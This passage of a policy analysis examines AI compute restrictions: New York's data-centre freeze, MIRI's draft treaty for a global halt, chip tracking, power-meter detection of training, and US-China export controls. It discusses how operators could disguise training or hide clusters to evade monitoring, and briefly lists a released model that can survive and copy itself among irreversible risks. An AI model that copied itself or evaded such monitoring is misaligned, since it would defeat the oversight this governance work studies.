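Critics predict that a state freeze will just move construction elsewhere. *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* (Higgins) reports that the head of a climate-risk company expects data centres to go to states with friendlier rules, while Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, fears they will go abroad. Neither gives figures for New York, and it is too early for any. The example of Johor suggests the critics are right where there is a good alternative nearby. But the number of alternatives is shrinking, and lobbyists told Long and Webb that the industry worries less about New York than about the precedent.

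Total AI compute falls only if sites or power are scarcer than chips. If chips are the bottleneck, a company that cannot install them in New York will install them in Ohio. Suppose even so that New York's freeze removed 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, which is surely too much. With compute growing 2.6-fold a year and methods improving threefold, the delay to AI development would be

ln(1 / 0.95) / (ln 2.6 + ln 3) ≈ 0.025 years,

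or about nine days. Anyone who supports a state moratorium in order to slow AI is likely to be disappointed.

If a national freeze stopped American compute from growing for a year while methods kept improving threefold, American developers would lose between five and six months of progress. This is an upper estimate, because data centres under construction would probably still open, and companies would try to build abroad. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objects that a blanket moratorium would “hand AI over to China”. If the United States now has seven times China's compute, and China's grew 2.6-fold during the year-long freeze, the American advantage would fall to 2.7-fold. Although China would struggle to expand its compute that fast under the chip controls, the objection has some force against the Sanders bill, but almost none against New York's order.

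The Brookings scholars Turner Lee and West make a further criticism in the title of *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. A freeze on new buildings places no duties on the companies that run existing data centres, of which New York already has more than 130. The state could finish its study, settle who pays for the power lines and lift the freeze without asking what anyone trains in those data centres.

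## An international halt enforced through chips

A worldwide halt to frontier AI would require governments to know what people train in data centres and stop some of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan, including a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban large training runs everywhere, put most AI chips under inspection and restrict research until the world could safely build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task.

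All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which favours a halt because it expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Barnett and Scher, whose later papers examine how to enforce a halt, are on the same team. Much of the evidence that a halt is feasible therefore comes from people who want one. They concede that no government currently has the political will to sign such a treaty.

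### The draft agreement

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would run the inspections. Scher and colleagues want both countries to join from the start because if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If a deal bound only those two countries, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

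The draft limits the number of operations in a training run as a substitute for limiting what models can do, which nobody can reliably predict before training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

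A developer seeking approval would have to hand over its code, give inspectors access to its data and use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities, and could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The ban starts at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the old BIS threshold. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that limit by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24, and people could go on using them under the ban. But the limit is based on the methods of 2025. If methods have improved threefold a year since August 2025, a run of 10^24 operations now achieves what about 4 × 10^24 did then, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used. At the median catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, it achieves what 40 × 10^24 did. Negotiators would probably have to lower the limit before anyone signed.

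Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared, inspected site. Sixteen H100s cost about US$500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. At half their top 8-bit speed, 16 H100s take about a week to complete 10^22 operations and two years to complete 10^24. A group just under the limit could therefore run small experiments but would struggle to complete a banned run.

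The deadline looks unrealistic even on the paper's own timeline. The paper estimates that governments could register sites with 10,000 or more H100s on the first day, those with 1,000 by day 10 and those with 100 by day 100, but would not finish registering clusters near the 16-chip limit until the second year.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the memory and processor factories to the declared sites. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally get permission to buy chips, while non-members would normally be refused. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could join, build factories and then leave.

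To find violations, members would use satellites and their intelligence services, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. A member could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, which the host country would have to open within 24 hours. A serious weakness is that challenge inspections need the council's consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the draft, gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no state has ever requested one. The draft partly compensates for this veto by letting the two countries run their own verification and see everything the technical body learns.

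A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. If those failed, or there was no time for them, members could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities in any country, signatory or not, if they had credible evidence of work there towards superintelligence. The other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

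The treaty would have no end date, and its restrictions could last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, experts agree on methods that work, and a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to take over development. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to disable its large clusters or hand them over.

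### A pause built into the hardware

Earlier in 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues) proposed a “Compute Pause Button” that relies more on the chips themselves. Six of the eight authors are independent researchers, one belongs to the campaign group PauseAI and one to Think Safe AI. The paper takes most of its mechanisms from earlier MIRI research, so it is not an independent check on that research.

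The proposed halt would combine controls inside chips, tracking of chips and customers, and legal limits on exports and production. Governments would give each chipmaker an annual quota, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for makers of controlled drugs.

The controls inside chips include offline licensing, which allows each chip a set number of operations. The chip then stops or slows down until an authority issues a new licence, which can arrive on a physical device if the chip has no internet connection. To start a pause, the authority stops renewing licences. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that developers could add offline licensing to existing chips through a software update within a year. A well-resourced owner might break the control or forge licences.

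A stronger version would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that counts operations. These processors would pass receipts to one another so an inspector could add up all the computation behind a finished model. The design needs several years of research. Even then, an owner might evade a cap on individual chips by splitting a large run into smaller ones.

Both proposals draw on arms control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed virtually all the stockpiles they declared. These treaties show that states will accept inspectors and give up weapons. But North Korea left the nuclear treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The nuclear treaty survived that failure, but MIRI thinks a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. The treaty MIRI proposes would therefore have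 to work better than any of the arms control treaties it is based on.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Scher and colleagues want companies to be able to keep serving existing models, so inspectors have to tell training from inference. One approach is to connect the chips with slow cables, which hamper training but leave inference usable because chips exchange much more data in training. This approach is becoming less reliable. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite researchers at Google DeepMind who trained models over connections with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed.

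Another approach is to detect training by measuring a data centre's electricity use from outside. During training, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm that inference lacks. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), working independently of MIRI, wrote a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts and tested it on a simulated data centre.

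The program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, when the meter took at least two readings a second. Each test lasted five minutes, so every site would have about three false alarms a day, and inspectors would need to combine many tests before accusing anyone. Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding the training. Over a full day, the program still detected at least 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective method, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small experiments, training disguised this way needed roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result.

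This is encouraging because the meter does not depend on hardware that the operator controls. But all the power data came from a model, and other work with a similar pattern of power use also sets off the alarm. Even a good power meter does not help with data centres that inspectors do not know about.

Operators would also declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could repeat some of the work to see whether the results matched. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence for such checks at the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors would not have to monitor each server.

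An owner could tamper with any of this equipment, so the draft provides for tamper-proof cameras and resident inspectors, at least until on-chip monitoring is reliable. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could withstand attacks by a capable state, and in 2025 they knew of little recent progress.

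Barnett and colleagues graded the readiness of these measures in July 2025. They saw no technical obstacle to tracking shipments, inspecting data centres or site-level monitoring. They gave their lowest grade, for measures without a working prototype, to monitoring through chips or software and to location tracking by chips. The grade for location tracking now looks too low, given the H100 prototype.

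If inspectors could not get enough assurance any other way, owners would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors from rival states could then confirm that the chips had no power, which is much easier than working out what a running chip is doing. But companies and the public would lose access to existing models as well as future ones, so Barnett treats this as a last resort.

### Why research would need limits too

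Better methods weaken a cap on training, so inspectors have to monitor ever smaller clusters. If methods improve threefold a year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to less than one within three years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, and Scher and colleagues think this would be wrong even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

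The draft would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on making or designing better AI chips. Some of this research could continue under monitoring. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

Scher lists 28 ways to verify such limits, five of which are really ways to prevent violations.

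| Target | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations | Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work are ready; lie detection is unreliable |
| Declared organisations (12) | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring of work computers; checks on chip-design software; checks on chip factories; signed statements from several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; training for researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in models; secure workplaces | Signed statements are easy to introduce; code review needs proof that it covers everything |
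| Declared chips (5) | Review of training runs for new methods; monitoring of what models are asked to do; review of training data; detection of banned experiments; approved models only | Most need substantial research |
| Spread of dangerous technology (3) | Preventing models that can automate AI research; stopping such models from spreading; protecting methods and data | Companies could not reliably keep secrets from a determined state |

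Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be best at finding secret projects. The American securities regulator offers a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than US$2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated checks that involve a human only when something looks wrong.

Reviewing training runs for new methods seems especially useful because a secret group may need a large cluster to turn its ideas into a powerful model. If the group used a declared cluster, inspectors would see a method in its code that was not on the approved list. The review would not detect a group that had a large enough secret cluster.

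Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, because most people and investors obey the law, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also matters less as AI systems take over the research, because a project then mostly needs chips rather than scarce experts, any of whom might report it.

This also undermines the draft's assumption that inspectors could concentrate on training. Scher and colleagues made it in August 2025, when they thought that running existing models did not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. Models now do part of the research themselves, so a treaty would probably have to cover inference too. Monitoring what models are doing works only if inspectors can find nearly every cluster capable of running them.

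### How governments could lose the option

In August 2026 Barnett listed 15 developments that could make a halt much harder or impossible, and rated whether governments could undo them.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Owners defeat the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse verification; states are unwilling to enforce the rules |
| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips spread too widely to track; chip production spreads; developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; world politics becomes less favourable |
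| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; a new approach needs far less training compute; somebody develops a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases one; somebody releases a model that can survive and copy itself |

These are Barnett's judgements, but the pattern makes sense. Governments can change their minds about inspections or search for chips, but nobody can undo the discovery of a better algorithm.

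Most AI chips are still in a few large data centres, but Barnett worries about how many are elsewhere. Even if 95 per cent of chips were easy to find, the rest might be enough for a dangerous training run. Better ways of training across many small sites would increase this risk, because each site could stay under the limit. The draft tries to prevent this by also limiting the memory of an unmonitored cluster. If that failed, governments could lower the size limit or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but either step would affect many more innocent people.

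The release of a dangerous model would be the hardest of these to contain. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a user needs only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Even before release, a developer that deleted every copy could not prove to a rival government that it had done so. Barnett therefore argues for stopping before anyone trains such a model. Barnett also counts models that substantially help to build something dangerous, so the leading developers may already be close to training one.

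Barnett knows of no reliable warning before a point of no return, and advises governments to prepare now without halting anything. Governments could require new chips to prove their location to work, encourage small users to rent chips instead of buying them, and keep chipmaking equipment in few countries. American chip controls could work against the last measure if critics are right that they push China to build its own supply chain.

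### Objections and replies

Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult problem. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find all sites with 1,000 H100s, and such a site could complete 10^24 operations in 12 days. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. If inspectors missed 1 per cent of these and somebody brought them together, the cluster could pass the treaty's limit in under two days and reach 10^26 operations in about six months. The reply is that a large secret project also needs suppliers, electricity and staff, and that sales records, spies and whistleblowers give governments several chances to notice. This argument is persuasive for a site with 100,000 chips, but much less so for a few thousand chips that a state is protecting.

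Military data centres raise a similar problem, since a government that is obeying the rules may still refuse to show them to a rival. The draft offers sensitive sites more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, but acknowledges that other members may find this unfair. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But counting missiles did not require either side to reveal what its computers were doing. Governments might find it easier to accept power meters installed outside a data centre than on-site inspectors.

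The limits on research would intrude on far more people. Scher warns that governments could use the same tools for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. American law already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. Scher and colleagues call restricting research “normally a bad idea”, but argue that a cap on chips would fail without it. They promise a narrow ban, but the draft lets the technical body change what the ban covers as AI changes, so researchers could not be sure that legal work would stay legal.

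The treaty would also concentrate power in governments, which would gather the chips, monitor the researchers and possibly gain the ability to switch data centres off remotely. The paper argues that the present race is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. This argument is strong if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. But it does little to address the position of countries other than the United States and China. Those countries would join debates only when the council invited them, and the council could ignore any amendments they suggested.

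Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would forgo useful capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead in AI. Existing models and specialised applications would soften the loss, and Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies the rest. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, 38 per cent of whom put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. Most respondents put it lower, and someone who thinks the risk is far below 10 per cent might expect decades without better general-purpose AI to do more harm than good.

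Some people who take the risk seriously think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. Others reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger ones may not be safe to rely on. Neither side can show that it is right without building the systems. This uncertainty favours caution, but it does not establish how many years of caution governments would be justified in imposing.

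Under the draft, a state that refused to join would be denied chips, then sanctioned, and finally threatened with force. Barnett thinks leaders frightened enough to stop their own AI development would also be willing to stop other countries'. That may be true when the other country is small, but the threat is much less credible against a nuclear power, and Forethought doubted that the United States or China would destroy the other's data centres under a similar deal. The draft also leaves most chips in place, so a country that openly broke the treaty could act fast. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 operations in under three hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that decommissioning the chips and their supply chain might force a violator to spend a decade rebuilding, but they judged the benefits of existing AI worth the shorter warning.

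They also describe how states could approach the treaty in six stages, beginning with joint declarations and shared information, and not limiting training until the third. The information-sharing that Trump and Xi agreed to in September resembles part of the first stage.

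## Expiry dates, reviews and conditions for lifting

The draft treaty could stay in force for decades. Restrictions on AI inputs have so far ended sooner, because they expired, a company met a regulator's demands, or officials changed their minds. How people expect a restriction to end also affects what they do while it lasts.

### Dates and conditions

A fixed expiry date gives the restricted party a reason to wait. Suppose Congress barred sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for exactly 18 months. At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, data-centre chips would roughly double in speed in that time, so a Chinese company that saved its budget could buy much faster chips when the ban ended. This would also help Washington, because a company that expects to buy from Nvidia again has less reason to adapt its software to Huawei's chips. But the company would have to believe the ban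 would end on time, which is unlikely after four years of changing American rules.

When a government suspends a restriction until a fixed date, buyers have a reason to act before that date. In November 2025, China paused some of its mineral export controls for a year. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) described the pause as a brief window in which companies could obtain licences and rethink their suppliers.

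Lifting a restriction once certain conditions are met avoids setting an arbitrary expiry date, but it can lead to disputes over whether the conditions have been met. Italy's data protection authority could easily check whether OpenAI had published a privacy notice, but it is much harder to check whether a laboratory has enough safeguards to resume training. Regulators therefore tend to choose conditions they can verify, even if those conditions address only part of the problem.

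### The SAFE Chips Act and its rival

Six senators from both parties introduced the *Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or SAFE Chips Act, on 4 December 2025, four days before Trump announced that China could buy the H200. The bill would make the Commerce Department refuse every licence to sell advanced data-centre chips to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies with headquarters or parent companies there. A chip would count as advanced if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 2,400 and a high enough performance density. The H20's TPP of about 2,370 is just below the lower threshold, while the H200's is far above both.

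*Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025) says the department would have to refuse licences for at least 30 months. After that it may change the thresholds, but the bill sets no end date, so the refusals continue if the department does nothing. The department could probably tighten the limits sooner, because the bill also covers any chip that BIS classifies as advanced in its own regulations.

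To change the thresholds, the department would need a majority vote of the End-User Review Committee, which is made up of officials from several departments and also manages the Entity List. This is a lower bar than the unanimous vote the committee normally needs to take a company off that list. At least 30 days before publishing the change, the department would also have to brief one committee in each house of Congress. It would have to explain why the change is in the national interest, how the resulting sales would affect leading Chinese AI companies and China's military and cyber capabilities, and how far the United States would keep its advantage in computing.

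Those are the right questions, and BIS did not have to answer them for Congress before it opened H200 sales. But the bill does not specify how large an advantage would be enough, and the committees could not veto the change. Fixed thresholds also become less restrictive as methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, one permitted chip could do the work of almost 16 of the same chips today after 30 months.

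BillTrack50 lists ten sponsors of the bill from both parties, but wtfvote.us' *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* records no action since the Senate referred it to the banking committee on the day it was introduced. Eastland reports that congressional leaders have agreed to put three chip measures in the annual defence package, and this bill isn't one of them. Unless Congress attaches it to another law first, it will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January.

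One of those three measures, the AI OVERWATCH Act, deals with many of the same issues. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes the version that a House committee passed by 42 votes to 2 in January. The Commerce Department would have to refuse all licences for chips more powerful than the H200. For the H200 and similar chips already on sale, it would have to notify Congress 30 days before approving a licence, and Congress could block the sale by passing a joint resolution. The department could not change the thresholds until 24 months after the administration submits a national AI strategy.

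Accounts of the later versions disagree about how long the ban would last. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) gives 18 months, Eastland gives "at least 18 months", and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent ban. They could all be describing similar provisions, since in the January version the ban itself had no end date and only the thresholds were frozen for a set period, as in the SAFE Chips Act. Congress has not yet released the final text.

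Notifying Congress is a weak check. The AI OVERWATCH Act copies the procedure for major arms sales, and Khawam reports that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to stop such sales since the 1970s without blocking one. The president can veto a resolution, so opponents usually need two-thirds of both houses. The useful part of the arms procedure is an informal review, in which the State Department shows proposed sales to congressional committees in confidence, usually 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. The department generally holds back a sale if a senior member objects, but it doesn't have to. In February 2025 the administration ignored an objection and went ahead with US$8 billion in arms sales to Israel.

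Khawam nevertheless prefers this kind of review to an outright ban on the most powerful chips, because a ban written into law can outlast the reasons for it. The 1998 law on commercial satellites supports this, since Congress did not let the president relax it until 2013. The counterargument is that a review that has never blocked a sale offers little protection against an administration determined to sell.

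### The truce of November 2025

Negotiators can also give up restrictions in exchange for concessions. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. Before that, a subsidiary that BIS had not listed by name could usually buy what its parent could not. BIS suspended the rule about six weeks after it took effect, as part of a trade truce that Trump and Xi had reached in Busan, South Korea.

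The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, after which the rule would return automatically and indefinitely. BIS promised to spend the year evaluating the security interests involved, but set no criteria for the decision. It estimated that the suspension would save exporters only 245 licence applications. That figure probably understates the rule's effect, since many exporters would drop a customer rather than apply for a licence.

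In return, China suspended the controls on rare earths, magnets and battery materials that it had announced in October 2025. It separately suspended, until 27 November 2026, a near-total ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and defence companies use. China had imposed the ban in December 2024. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* notes that many people saw the ban as retaliation for American chip restrictions. Exporters still needed ordinary licences, and China kept its ban on sales to American military users.

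None of these suspensions ended on its original date. On 23 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027. According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Bessent said China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm products. The wider talks covered mutual tariff cuts on US$30 billion of goods, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

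BIS took another six weeks to confirm that the extension covered the Affiliates Rule. In the meantime, National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) advised exporters to prepare for the rule's return. BIS published the extension on 9 November, the day before the rule was due to take effect again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension. BIS had also set aside public comments on the rule for the second time, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

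On the same day, China extended its suspension of new rare-earth controls to 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. It later extended the suspension for gallium and the other minerals to 27 January. The two leaders met in Shenzhen in November but did not agree on a further extension, according to HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026). They are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

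The truce barely affected the main chip limits, which already apply to any company with a Chinese parent. The Affiliates Rule probably matters more for the equipment and parts that subsidiaries of listed companies buy. The best argument for the exchange is that the United States needs Chinese minerals to make chips and weapons, and Washington had few other ways to get them quickly. But BIS wrote the rule to stop companies from evading security controls, and whether the rule returns now depends partly on farm purchases. Each government also has a reason to impose new restrictions so that it can trade them away later. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* suggested from the start that the rule might remain a bargaining tool, citing the words "absent a future extension" in the notice.

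### Rules that nobody enforces

A government can also stop enforcing a rule without repealing it, as BIS did with the AI Diffusion Rule. This is quick and requires no replacement, but officials can resume enforcement, so a cautious company may keep complying while a bolder competitor does not. The repeal in November 2026 removed the rule's exemptions as well as its duties. Holland & Knight list two exemptions that the rule had created, along with its approval programme for data centres. Until the repeal, exporters could not be sure that they could still use them.

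### What happens to temporary laws

Some of the best-known temporary laws lapsed and others became permanent, and research on sunset clauses gives no single rate at which such rules lapse. In 2001 the US Congress put end dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal and the two provisions lapsed. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and renewed it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. The federal ban on assault weapons ended on schedule in 2004 because Congress did not vote to renew it.

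The Export Administration Act, the law behind American export controls, expired in August 2001, but this had almost no effect on what exporters could sell. The president declared a national emergency and used emergency powers to keep the same regulations in force, and he and his successors renewed the emergency every year until Congress passed a new law in 2018.

Reviews are also expensive. The political scientist Richard Kearney reported in 1990 that 36 American states had passed laws since 1976 that would close public agencies unless the legislature renewed them, and that 12 of those states had by then repealed or suspended the process. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel found in 2015 that bills in Congress were more likely to pass if they contained a sunset clause, which suggests that legislators accept temporary measures they might otherwise oppose. If legislators then renew these measures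 routinely, the clause has helped to create permanent rules.

This evidence comes from other fields, and famous laws are not a random sample. Still, it suggests that an end date alone rarely makes legislators examine whether a rule works. They also need evidence about the rule's effects before that date.

### How the AI restrictions ended

The restrictions on chips, data and data centres ended in very different ways.

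| Measure | What ended it | Who decided | Evidence required | If nobody had acted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 licence refusals | A deal on sharing the proceeds | US administration | None made public | Sales stay blocked | About 4 months |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Non-enforcement, then repeal | BIS | None made public | Rule stays | 4 months, then 18 more to repeal |
| Affiliates Rule | Suspension under the trade truce | US and Chinese leaders | None made public | Rule stays | About 6 weeks |
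| Italy's order to OpenAI | Changes to the service | Data protection authority | Notices and tools it could inspect | Order stays | 29 days |
| Brazil's order to Meta | A compliance plan | Data protection authority | Specific commitments | Order stays, with daily fines | 59 days |
| Hamburg's order to Facebook | Expiry | European Data Protection Board, which declined to extend it | Proof of urgency | Order lapses | 3 months |
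| Singapore's data-centre pause | A competition for new capacity | Government | Efficiency of each project | Pause stays | About 3 years |
| Dublin's grid standstill | A new national policy | Energy regulator | Matching generation or storage | Standstill stays | About 4 years |
| Dutch data-centre freeze | Permanent national rules | Government | None, as it had an end date | Freeze lapses | 9 months |

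The orders to OpenAI and Meta ended within weeks because each company could do most of what the regulator wanted on its own. The data-centre restrictions took longer to end because governments had to write rules or find more electricity. None of the three chip measures ended because of evidence that it had worked or failed. The administration could argue that ending the H20 restriction would keep China dependent on American suppliers, but it did not publish a test of that argument.

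### What a workable review needs

Reviewers need a stated aim to judge a restriction against. Otherwise, any benefit of lifting it can justify doing so. If a chip limit exists to keep China behind in military AI, Nvidia's lost revenue is a cost of the limit but doesn't show whether it works. The government can still decide that the cost is too high, but it should have to acknowledge that lifting the limit gives up some security.

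The government also has to choose a measure of success in advance. For the chip controls, this could be how many months Chinese models lag on a set of tests, also chosen in advance. British and American estimates for the same models do not match exactly, so with a single threshold, measurement error could make the rules change back and forth. Two thresholds would work better. For example, the government might consider looser limits only if the lag is above nine months and tighter ones only if it is below five. Chinese companies could keep their best models away from the tests, so the reviewer should also track how much compute China can use, which is harder to hide.

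The reviewer should be named, have access to confidential data and preferably not be the agency that wrote the rule. Under the SAFE Chips Act, the department proposing to loosen the limits would also write the assessment for Congress. Mast's release of licensing records shows that a congressional committee can get better information than the public, but it came months too late to influence the approvals the records described.

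Whether a restriction should lapse or continue by default depends on which mistake is harder to undo. A government cannot recall chips once they are in Shanghai, so a limit on selling them should probably stay unless the reviewer decides to lift it. An interim order against a company that no regulator has yet found guilty should lapse unless the authority can justify it, as European law provides. If a restriction continues by default, requiring officials to publish a reasoned decision by a deadline would make it harder for them to leave it in place out of habit.

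The government should lift a restriction in stages and be able to stop partway. It could license a small batch of chips, wait for them to arrive and measure what changed before approving more. BIS instead approved hundreds of thousands of H200s and similar AMD chips before any had shipped.

Singapore's reopening comes close to meeting all of these requirements. The government wanted to limit the strain that data centres put on electricity and land, it published an efficiency standard before companies submitted their bids, and its own agencies judged the results. No new capacity was available by default. The government released a small amount, then promised more, and could have stopped after the first round. The main weakness was that the standard came only after a pause of about three years, so for much of that time companies could not know what would end it.

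The suspension of the Affiliates Rule meets only some of the requirements. BIS had stated the rule's aim and set a clear default, and the suspension is easy to reverse. But BIS lifted the whole rule at once, did not choose a way to measure whether listed companies were buying more through their subsidiaries, and did not use the public's comments. When the date came, the two governments decided the matter in trade talks. The rule will return after 10 January unless they agree otherwise, and BIS has published nothing that would let an outsider judge how much the suspension has weakened security.
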